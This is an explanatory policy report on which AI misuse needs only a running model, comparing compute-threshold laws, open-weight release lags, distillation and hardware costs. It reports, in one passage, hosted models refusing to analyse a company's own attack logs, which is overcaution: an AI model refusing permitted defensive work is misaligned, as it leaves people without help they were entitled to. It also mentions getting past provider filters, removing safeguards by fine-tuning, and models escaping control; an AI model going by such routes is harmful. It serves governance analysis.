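# Which AI misuse needs only a running model, and what training-compute controls miss

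## Training, fine-tuning and running a model, and the rules on training compute

AI misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to harm others, for instance by defrauding them, breaking into their computers or getting help with a weapon. A scammer may need only a chatbot that millions of people already use. Another misuser may first have to adapt an existing model, and some plans would require a model more capable than any that exists. Governments that regulate the most advanced AI have mostly written their rules around training, the stage at which a developer creates a model, and they measure a training run by the computing power it uses. How much misuse such rules can prevent depends on how a model is made and what it takes to use one afterwards.

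### Weights, training and inference

A large language model is a file of numbers plus a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The numbers are called weights, or parameters, and the biggest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. California's frontier AI law, reproduced online as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps to determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. The weights contain everything the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of the file has the model.

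Pretraining produces a model's weights. The developer starts with random values and feeds the program an enormous body of text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the program predicts the next token, compares its prediction with the actual token, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the predictions are good, and the weights encode grammar, facts, programming and much else.

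Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a much smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests; a hospital might fine-tune the same model on medical notes. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, fine-tuning and similar enhancements take far less computing power than pretraining. The leading developers have since begun to use a lot of computing power for reinforcement learning, a form of further training based on scores for the model's own attempts. This has narrowed the gap for them, but it remains wide for outsiders who adapt someone else's model.

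Inference means running the trained model without changing its weights. The program uses the weights to compute one new token from the user's text, adds that token to the text, and repeats the step.

### What each stage costs

Engineers measure this work in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. A chip's speed is its number of operations per second, and the article on compute thresholds compares the total for a training run to the distance a car has travelled. Two rules of thumb give good estimates for standard language models:

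- Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- Inference FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token

The 2 arises because each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition whenever the model processes a token. Training also requires working backwards through the model to find how much each weight contributed to the error. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, which brings the total to 6. For the many recent models that activate only some of their weights for each token, only the active weights count.

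Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, in July 2024 after training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The first formula puts the training compute at 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Running the model takes about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A fraudster who used it to write a million emails of 500 tokens each would need about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one hundred-thousandth of the compute Meta used for training. Running the model would use as much compute as training it only after about 47 trillion tokens, three times the number in the training data.

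Training also takes far more hardware than running a model. A leading AI chip of 2024 performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so training Llama 3.1 405B on one chip would have taken about 3,000 years. Meta used up to 16,000 chips and finished within months. The chips needed very fast links because they were all working on one shared set of weights and had to combine their corrections after each step before starting the next. A slow connection would have left thousands of them idle. Once trained, the model takes up about 405 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, which fits on one server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. A second copy can run on another server without exchanging any data with the first. Smaller models can run on a laptop.

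Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that most AI computing power goes into inference, because popular services answer so many requests. A company with a worldwide service needs data centres as conspicuous as any training cluster, but someone misusing a model needs only enough computing power to carry out the crime.

### Why training compute is an attractive target

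Sastry and colleagues also set out the standard case for governing AI through computing power ("compute"). Chips are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and finished models can be copied, and the paper identifies four features of compute that help regulators. Large training runs are detectable because they take thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning that a seller or cloud company can deny them to a particular customer, which nobody can do with a published algorithm. Computing power is also quantifiable, so regulators can measure it in standard units and verify the count. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated, with a handful of firms dominating chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines used in fabrication. Governments can use these features to see who is building what, steer resources towards projects they favour,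 and stop training runs that break their rules.

Rules based on training compute can also impose duties before a model exists, since a developer can estimate the compute for a run before starting it, as the article on compute thresholds notes. Because large runs are expensive, a high threshold also does not affect universities and small firms.

Nearly all of this depends on size. A frontier training run is visible because it is enormous, whereas one server running a finished model looks much like any other server. Sastry and colleagues themselves advise governments to exempt small-scale computing, and they list among the approach's limits that some narrow models are dangerous but take little compute to train. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues' summary of the paper, mentions AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures. It outperformed people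 at this task after a training run of fewer than 10^23 operations, a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took.

Better algorithms also make thresholds less effective over time. The article on compute thresholds cites research in which algorithmic improvements had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, an ability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^24 three years later. Heim and colleagues argue that the importance of this depends on whether relative or absolute capability matters more, because the few developers with the most chips will probably still produce the most capable models. Their argument is strong where the danger comes from having a better model than everyone else, but weak for much ordinary misuse. A model that can write a convincing fraudulent letter can still be used for fraud after better models exist.

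### The rules as they stand in December 2026

Most of the rules use a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a developer has certain duties. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* recommends using such thresholds to pick out models for closer scrutiny, but cautions that training compute is an imprecise guide to how harmful a model may be.

The European Union's AI Act sets the lowest general threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists this provision as in force. The count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data before release, and a separate rule covers companies that modify someone else's model. California, New York and Illinois set a threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including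 any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the European threshold but below the American one.

Under the state laws, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A "large" frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three acts and finds their definitions materially identical. The acts differ mainly in deadlines, registration and audits.

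| Rule | Training-compute trigger | Who has duties | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Providers of general-purpose models | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Frontier developers | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers also publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
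| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Frontier developers | As in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents; large developers register with the state | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Frontier developers | As in New York; large developers also pay for a yearly independent audit | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; risk plans and audits start in 2028 |
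| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Companies training such models | Tell the federal government about the training; share safety-test results | Revoked in January 2025 |

None of the thresholds bans a model. A company may train one with 10^27 FLOP in California and release it worldwide if it publishes the required documents and reports incidents. New York comes closest to requiring a licence. Under the amended RAISE Act, printed as New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the act gives the supervising office no explicit power to reject a model as too dangerous, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed. Other violations carry penalties of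 up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The state is preparing to enforce the law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes a dedicated unit that the attorney general announced in November, with registration already open.

These state laws also address few harms. All three define "catastrophic risk" in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Fraud against thousands of separate victims would hardly count as a single incident, and a cyberattack that a person closely directs falls outside the clause on cyberattacks.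 California's legislators recognized part of this gap, writing in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation.

The United States currently has no federal compute threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set one in October 2023. When Sastry and colleagues wrote four months later, no publicly known model had reached it. President Trump revoked the order on taking office. His administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. In June 2026 the administration set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators had considered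 a much stronger draft, which would let the federal government block a model outright and would override state AI laws.

Export controls apply to hardware, place duties on the companies that sell or export it, and set no threshold for any model. In October 2022 the United States prohibited the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI and restricted exports of the equipment and software for making them. It tightened the rules a year later and has changed them several times since, most recently in November 2026 to cover some remote use of chips in overseas data centres. A chip that can train a model can also run one, so the controls also limit large-scale inference in the countries they target. However, they deliberately exempt gaming chips, and Sastry and colleagues warn that consumer hardware may become powerful enough for the uses the controls were meant to block.

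### Open-weight and hosted models

After training, a developer decides how to let others use the model. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and customers send it requests over the internet. The main models of OpenAI and Anthropic work this way. The provider can log requests, refuse some and close an abuser's account. An open-weight model, such as Llama 3.1 405B, is a file that anyone can download, run and modify. Cloud companies also host many open-weight models, so the same model may be available with or without supervision.

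California's act treats both hosting a model and releasing its weights as deployment, with the same duties. But the provider of a hosted model can respond to misuse when it finds it, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Ansari examined twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI at the point of use and found that fifteen already had a commercial technical basis, though those ratings apply to models on major commercial services. Controls that depend on a platform are weaker when people run open weights on their own machines, and fine-tuning can remove the safeguards inside the model. Ansari also found that none of the threshold regimes in the survey attaches any obligation to inference. The three state acts likewise place no duties on a person who downloads a frontier model and only runs it, because that person is not a frontier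 developer.

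## How to tell which stage a misuse needs

How much this gap in the law matters depends on how many misusers only need to run a model. We can classify a misuse for a particular harm, misuser and date by the least extra training that person would need, given the models they can already get. If they need none, the misuse is inference-only. If a small amount of training on top of an existing model would be enough, the misuse depends on fine-tuning. If they would need a training run close to the largest of the day, it depends on frontier training.

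A misuse is classified by what it needs at the least, even if the people behind it do more. A gang may fine-tune a model on its best scam letters to save time, though the unmodified model would have worked. Its fraud is still inference-only, because if a rule stopped the fine-tuning, the gang would just use the unmodified model.

### A formal version

Write h for the harm, a for the misuser and t for the date. M(a, t) is the set of models accessible to a at t. It includes a blank model with random weights, so that training from scratch counts as an option. For each model m in the set, x(m) is the smallest number of FLOP of further training after which a could use m to cause h, with the skills, tools and running time that a can afford. The extra training that the misuse needs is then:

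- X(h, a, t) = the smallest x(m) among all the models m in M(a, t)

The misuse is inference-only when X is zero. It depends on fine-tuning when X is a small fraction of the compute used to train the chosen model, and on frontier training when X is close to the compute of the largest training runs at date t.

According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the compute used for pretraining, and took about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Under the guidelines described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, 1% is 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP and a third is about 1.3 × 10^25. Even the 1% run would take nearly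 four years on a server with eight leading chips of 2024, so most individual misusers who fine-tune a model will use far less than either amount.

Some cases fall between the three classes. For example, a narrow biological model trained from scratch may take much more compute than a typical fine-tuning run and much less than a frontier model. In such cases the FLOP count is more useful than the class name.

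Some developers already test their models in a similar way. According to *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than what the model can do at its best.

### Why the date and the misuser matter

Suppose that in January 2027 a company trains the first model capable of some harmful task. In March it starts offering the model on its own servers, with filters that block the task, and in June it improves the filters. In December another developer releases an equally capable open-weight model without effective safeguards. The table shows how this misuse is classified for three different misusers.

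| Misuser | December 2026 | March 2027 | June 2027 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone criminal who cannot get past any filter | Frontier training | Frontier training | Frontier training | Inference-only |
| Gang that can get past the first filters but not the improved ones | Frontier training | Inference-only | Frontier training | Inference-only |
| Spy agency that steals the weights in February | Frontier training | Inference-only | Inference-only | Inference-only |

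"Frontier training" in the criminal's row means that the criminal cannot cause the harm until someone else trains a suitable model and the criminal gains access to it.

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that developers describe the people they are worried about by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. Each can change which class a misuse falls into. An experienced fraudster may need a model only to write fluent letters in a foreign language, whereas a beginner may need a better model to plan the whole scheme. Someone who can wait a year may be able to download a model that would take a frontier training run to produce today. Goemans and colleagues add restricted assets, such as a government's secret list of software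 flaws, which might let a state misuse an ordinary model in ways nobody else could.

For open-weight models, the class can move only towards inference-only. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so the set of open models available to a misuser only grows. Adding models to a set cannot raise the smallest x(m) in it, so X stays the same or falls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risks from released weights as international and irreversible. Removing a model's safeguards may take some fine-tuning, but only one person has to do it. If that person posts the altered copy, the same misuse is inference-only for everyone who downloads it.

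This holds only as long as the harm doesn't become harder to cause. If banks introduce better checks or software companies fix the flaws attackers were using, a model that was good enough for a crime in 2026 may no longer be, though these changes don't make the model unavailable. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) use "adaptation" for such measures, which reduce the damage from an AI capability without changing who has it.

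### Stopping the misuser or stopping the developer

A training control could prevent a misuse in two ways. It could stop any training the misuser would have to do, or it could stop or delay the developer who trains the model in the first place. The second ability is the control's upstream reach.

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI system to its damage into five steps: development, diffusion to users, use, initial harm and wider impact. A fraudster who runs Llama 3.1 405B enters at the third step and trains nothing, so limiting the fraudster's own training would have no effect. But Meta had to train the model first, and a rule that prevented that training would have kept it from the fraudster, though the fraudster might then have used another developer's model. In the formal version, limiting the misuser's training makes the extra X harder to supply, while upstream reach keeps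 models out of the set M.

Sastry and colleagues base much of their case for regulating development on this upstream effect. They accept that governments will also regulate the use of AI, but doubt that this would be enough for the most severe risks. Authorities could hardly find every copy of a model, and the people running the copies may be criminals or foreign states. Some harms also spread far beyond the computer where they start, as when someone uses a model to design a pathogen and then shares the design. The paper compares compute controls with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which regulates chemical weapons and their precursors.

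In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that a government cannot count on a developer deleting a dangerous model, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and nobody can reliably prove that they are all gone. Barnett therefore considers an international ban on training above a set amount of compute, with all sizeable clusters of AI chips gathered in monitored data centres. The ban would still allow people to run existing models.

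Such a ban would have a lot of upstream reach. Current thresholds have much less because they don't forbid any model, though the duties they impose may make developers slower or more careful.

Even a strict rule has to cover every developer who could produce the model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) uses a simple framework to explain why this gets harder. The same spending on compute buys more performance each year as chips and algorithms improve. The biggest spenders therefore reach a new capability first, companies with moderate budgets reach it later, and eventually individuals can afford it. The paper first assumes that people can use only models they train themselves, in which case X would fall gradually for everyone. It then drops this assumption, because people can also use hosted models, download released weights or steal them. A release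 can immediately reduce X to zero for people who could never have trained anything. A rule that stops only the leading developers would therefore only delay the capability, though the delay may be very valuable if others use it to prepare.

### The argument that inference-only misuse escapes training controls

A common argument against relying on training controls has three premises:

1. The misuser trains nothing.
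2. A model good enough for the misuse is already accessible.
3. Training controls act only on training.

It follows, supposedly, that training controls cannot prevent inference-only misuse.

By definition, the misuser trains nothing, which also fits the way people use AI. Ansari distinguishes the developer who trains a model from the company that serves it, the user who sends it requests, and the person who fine-tunes it or builds software around it. A model has one developer and may have millions of users. The premise would become less clear if models kept learning after release, since using them would then change their weights. Goemans and colleagues treat this as a future prospect and note that today's language models are largely static.

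For many crimes, there is good evidence that a good enough model is already accessible. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) estimated the computing power needed for campaigns of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. Puri took the scale of each campaign from a real case, broke it down into pieces of text, sound and images, and measured the computing power needed to generate these with open models of fewer than 30 billion parameters. Ten V100 chips would exceed even the upper estimate for every campaign. US export controls do not cover these older chips, and a buyer could get ten second-hand for a few thousand dollars. The study did not measure whether the campaigns would succeed, and Puri concedes that models of this size had not yet been fully proven to carry them out well enough. Open models have improved since, so this reservation matters less now.

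But the premise is false for models that nobody has trained yet. Suppose a cyberattack in 2029 requires a model more capable than any of today's, and a company trains one in 2028 and releases the weights. The attack is then inference-only, but a control that stopped the company in 2028, and anyone else able to train such a model, would have prevented it. To tell whether a training control could have prevented a misuse, we therefore need to know whether a good enough model was already accessible when the control took effect, as well as whether the misuse was inference-only when it happened.

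Some of the duties that a training-compute threshold triggers continue after training ends, and the European duties on security and incident reporting can affect later misuse. But all of these duties fall on the developer, and they do little once the weights are public. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that the line between training and use may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation as more of a system's ability comes from fine-tuning and from computation at the time of use.

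So the argument is sound for models that people can already download, and no training rule will change what those models can do for a criminal. For future models, the outcome depends on whether a rule is in place before the training run, whether it prevents or delays the run, and whether other developers can get around it.

### Hard cases

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can run it without training anything, so for the thief the misuse is inference-only. Nothing changes for other people unless the thief posts the file online, which makes the model effectively open-weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025, but security varied across the industry and might not withstand sophisticated attackers. Stolen weights would pose much the same risks as open ones, according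 to the report, possibly without any of the safeguards. Leaks can have the same effect. Meta's first Llama model appeared online one week after the company began giving it to researchers on request, according to Bernardi and colleagues.

A training threshold can also reduce inference-only misuse without stopping any training, because it can require developers to guard their weights against theft. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that both open weights and the security of closed ones would matter less if the best results required a lot of computing power each time someone used the model, because having the weights would not be enough.

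The provider of a hosted model can ban a user, and misuse that was inference-only may stop being so once the user loses access, as for the gang in the table. How much a ban achieves depends on what else the user can run, and it matters most when the hosted model is much more capable than every open one. James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, reported that the AI platform Hugging Face was investigating a break-in to its systems in July 2026 when Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus models refused to analyse the attack logs. Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, instead. It was defending itself, but a banned criminal can switch models in the same way.

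Restricting access to a model does not always keep people out. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that a handful of people in a private chat group still gained access on the day of the announcement, partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor. The group could then use Mythos without copying its weights.

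A weak model can also become much stronger with good tools and a long running time. Goemans and colleagues give the example of Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters. With a technique that repeatedly combines the model's own attempts at an answer, it performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Misuse of such a system is inference-only, however elaborate the software around the model, because the model's weights stay the same. Goemans and colleagues group narrow fine-tuning with these improvements because all of them come after the developer's main training, but this report has to treat it separately because it changes the weights. Running time can also be an obstacle. If a task would take a weak model thousands of chips for a month, the model is not sufficient for a person with one server, though it may be for a government.

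Finally, some people use AI for a crime when a search engine would have worked just as well. X is zero here, but only because the person needs no model. Counting such a case as inference-only misuse would exaggerate the harm that training controls miss, since the crime would have happened without AI. The comparison should therefore include only cases where AI gives the misuser some uplift, meaning that the person achieves more with it than with other available tools.

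Uplift is hard to measure because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Zhang describes a related idea, marginal risk, as how much introducing a given model raises the risk beyond what people can already do, and notes that a suitable baseline is often hard to establish. The baseline for a new model includes the older models that misusers already have, so someone might gain a great deal from AI but almost nothing from the newest model. For existing models, the relevant measure is how much AI helps the misuser at all, while a training control's effect on future models is valuable only to the extent that the next model would add to that help.

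On the evidence available in December 2026, most AI-assisted phishing, fraud and influence operations, and much ordinary cybercrime, need only a running model. Sexual deepfakes often depend on fine-tuning, though many users run a model that someone else has adapted. The misuses most likely to need frontier training are the most damaging cyberattacks and biological weapons, because a future model might enable harm that today's accessible models do not.

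## How fast frontier abilities reach models anyone can run

A misuse that depends on frontier training needs only a running model once the misuser can get one that is good enough. For general abilities, this has usually happened within a year. The delay depends on the misuser's computer and on how ability is measured. Estimates of how far the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in 2026 range from about two to ten months.

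### Four ways an ability spreads

Frontier abilities reach the public most directly when a developer publishes a model's weights. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also publish the training data and code. Misusing a model requires only its weights, though researchers may need the data and code to reproduce it. Meta and the French company Mistral released the best-known early open-weight models. Since 2025 most of the leading ones have come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu.

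Abilities also spread because training gets cheaper, so more developers can afford to produce a model of a given quality. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Something similar has happened with language models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. When it came out in January 2026, it scored about the same as xAI's closed Grok 4, released six months earlier, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Epoch's much rougher estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By these estimates, Grok 4 is above the European and American thresholds for general-purpose models, while Kimi K2.5 is below all of them.

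In distillation, a developer fine-tunes a small model to reproduce a large model's answers to many questions, often including its written-out reasoning. DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with its large reasoning model R1. Epoch AI has collected scores on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science on which guessing gets 25%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B had scored 47%, and a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs scored 62%. In May 2025 a distilled model with only 8 billion parameters scored 61%, one point more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored the previous October. Anyone who can query a hosted model can collect its answers for distillation, even if the model isn't open, unless the provider notices and cuts them off.

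Quantization shrinks a finished model by storing each weight less precisely. Developers commonly publish weights as 16-bit numbers, which can take 65,536 values, whereas a 4-bit number can take only 16. The software therefore divides the weights into small groups and stores a scale for each group, which determines what the 16 values stand for. The compressed model's answers differ slightly from the original's but are usually not much worse. Ordinary quantization involves no training, so misuse of a quantized model is still inference-only.

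### What fits on which computer

To run at full speed, a model has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. The basic arithmetic is simple:

- Memory for the weights, in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

The largest model in the table below is Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) described it as by far the largest open-weight model at the time, almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4.

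| Model | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware that can hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | 60 GB | 15 GB | One gaming card with 32 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | About 200 GB | Four data-centre chips with 80 GB each |
| Amazon Ergo, 1.1 trillion parameters | 2.2 TB | 550 GB | Eight data-centre chips with 80 GB each |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | Eight data-centre chips with 288 GB each |

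In practice, a model needs more memory than this. Epoch AI allows 0.54 bytes per parameter at 4 bits, about 7 GB for the intermediate results that the program keeps while handling 8,000 tokens of text, and 2 GB for other software. On these assumptions, a model with 30 billion parameters takes about 25 GB. That is slightly too much for Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB, but it fits on the 32 GB RTX 5090, which can hold up to about 40 billion parameters. Longer answers take more memory, and at 20,000 tokens, the average for some reasoning models, the same model would not fit on the RTX 5090 either. The user could compress the model further, which would make it less accurate, or move part of it to the computer's ordinary memory, which would make it slower.

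Someone with a good home computer can run models of up to about 40 billion parameters on a graphics card that cost under $2,500 in 2025, and no outside company sees what they do with the models.

A server with eight data-centre chips costs several hundred thousand dollars, which companies, universities, governments and rich criminal groups can afford. With the newest chips, such a server can hold even Kimi K3 in memory.

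Everyone else can rent such servers by the hour from cloud companies and load any open-weight model onto them. Other companies host open-weight models and charge by the token. One of these, Fireworks, was handling more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). A million fraudulent emails of 500 tokens each would be one eighty-thousandth of that daily volume. Renting leaves a record, because the company has at least the customer's account and payment details.

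These are the minimum requirements for running a single copy of a model. Running many copies, or letting one reason for a long time, takes more hardware, which is why Ord argues that open weights may come to matter less.

### Why the leaders stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency* also puts its framework in mathematical form. A developer spends an amount of money i on computing power. The function f_h gives the number of operations this buys, and f_a gives the performance that a developer can get from that many operations. The trained model's performance p is then:

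- p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions rise over time as chips and algorithms improve. Reaching a given level of performance therefore costs less over time, which the paper calls the access effect, and a given budget buys more performance, which it calls the performance effect.

The paper cites research finding that AI chips' operations per dollar doubled about every two years and that better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. If language models followed both trends, the cost of a given ability would fall by a factor of about 3.6 a year. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. At this rate, training an equally capable model would cost about $2.2 million after three years and about $175,000 after five. But a developer who spent $100 million after three years would get as much training as $4.5 billion would have bought at the start.

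The biggest spenders have widened their lead by raising their budgets and keeping more of their best methods secret. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter on open models, describes the result as perpetual catch-up, in which closed models keep becoming able to do new and more valuable tasks.

Frontier models' lead matters less on tasks where performance has a ceiling. The paper gives the example of reading handwritten digits, which programs could do with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s. Later improvements hardly mattered, and everyone else could catch up. Some kinds of misuse, such as writing fraudulent letters, probably have a ceiling too, so it hardly matters how far open models trail on them.

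A lead matters most when models compete directly, because the better model tends to win. The paper suggests that leading developers could use their head start to build defences, for example by finding software flaws before attackers with weaker models do, but warns that this may not work in fields that strongly favour the attacker. Where it can work, defenders have roughly the length of the release lag to prepare.

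### How far behind open models are

Most estimates of the lag start with an open-weight model's score and count back to the date a closed model first reached it. In August 2025 Epoch AI made a similar estimate for models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card. It fitted one trend line to the best scores of these models and another to the best scores of any model, then measured the average time between the lines. The lag was 6.3 months on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, a little over 7 months on each of two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

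Open-weight models of any size were closer to the frontier. Using its own index, Epoch AI found in October 2025 that they had trailed the best closed models by about three months on average since the start of 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap closed for a while in 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B scored level with the best closed model. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag for the year so far at four months, counting an open model as caught up if the closed model's score was not significantly better. When it required the open model to score higher, the average lag was six months.

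Estimates from later in 2026 are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculated a lag of about 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used another Artificial Analysis index to compare models as of 3 December. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

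Some measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months for hacking ability. A 2026 comparison over 17 benchmarks measured the time between a closed model first passing a certain score and an open model doing the same. It found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to have seen. The difference may come partly from how people run the tests, since they often use open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions can work slightly worse than the original. But Epoch AI also reports that open models do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones.

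DeepSeek V4 Pro's measured lag behind the frontier depends heavily on the test. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb recorded a gap of 2.2 months on Artificial Analysis's main index, the smallest in that analysis. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the same model in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. The eight-month figure is probably the better guide for someone who wants to use a model for a long and unfamiliar task.

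It is also hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models have caught up with the first leading closed model of each era about twice as fast as in the era before. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the start of the era of AI agents. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the trend on Artificial Analysis's main index and got a lag of zero on that date. Dborin did not take this result seriously, because the average lag over 18 tests had stayed at just under five months. Raschka's figure of 93 days is for the same date.

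The lag could also grow. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users.

All of these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's public release, but a training control has to take effect before that. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also assume that Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the company released Fable 5. Adding 114 days to a lag of three to eight months gives roughly seven months to a year between the end of a frontier training run and an equally capable open-weight model. Society could use that time to prepare, provided the developer tells someone what the model can do.

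### Small models on tests and in use

Models also now need fewer parameters to reach the same score. Puri, a researcher at RAND, measured this in January 2026 with results for more than 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard. Puri averaged each model's scores on six tests covering mathematics, science, reasoning and following instructions. For each date, Puri then calculated the 25th percentile of size among models above a given average score. For an average score of 35%, this size fell about tenfold in a year.

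The data have serious limits. The highest average on the leaderboard was only 52%, so the trend may not hold for the strongest models. The leaderboard closed in February 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the results don't cover models released since. Puri also had to infer when each model was created from the date a settings file first appeared online. If a developer later improved a model in the same place, the analysis would date the better score too early. Puri checked the inferred dates for three well-known model families against their public announcements, and they matched.

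If the size needed to match a given model kept falling tenfold a year, a model as good as the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 would fit on a 32 GB gaming card about 22 months after K3's release, in the spring of 2028. With Epoch's lag of 6 to 12 months for gaming cards, this would happen by the spring of 2027. Both trends come from a time when open models were much smaller, so neither date is reliable.

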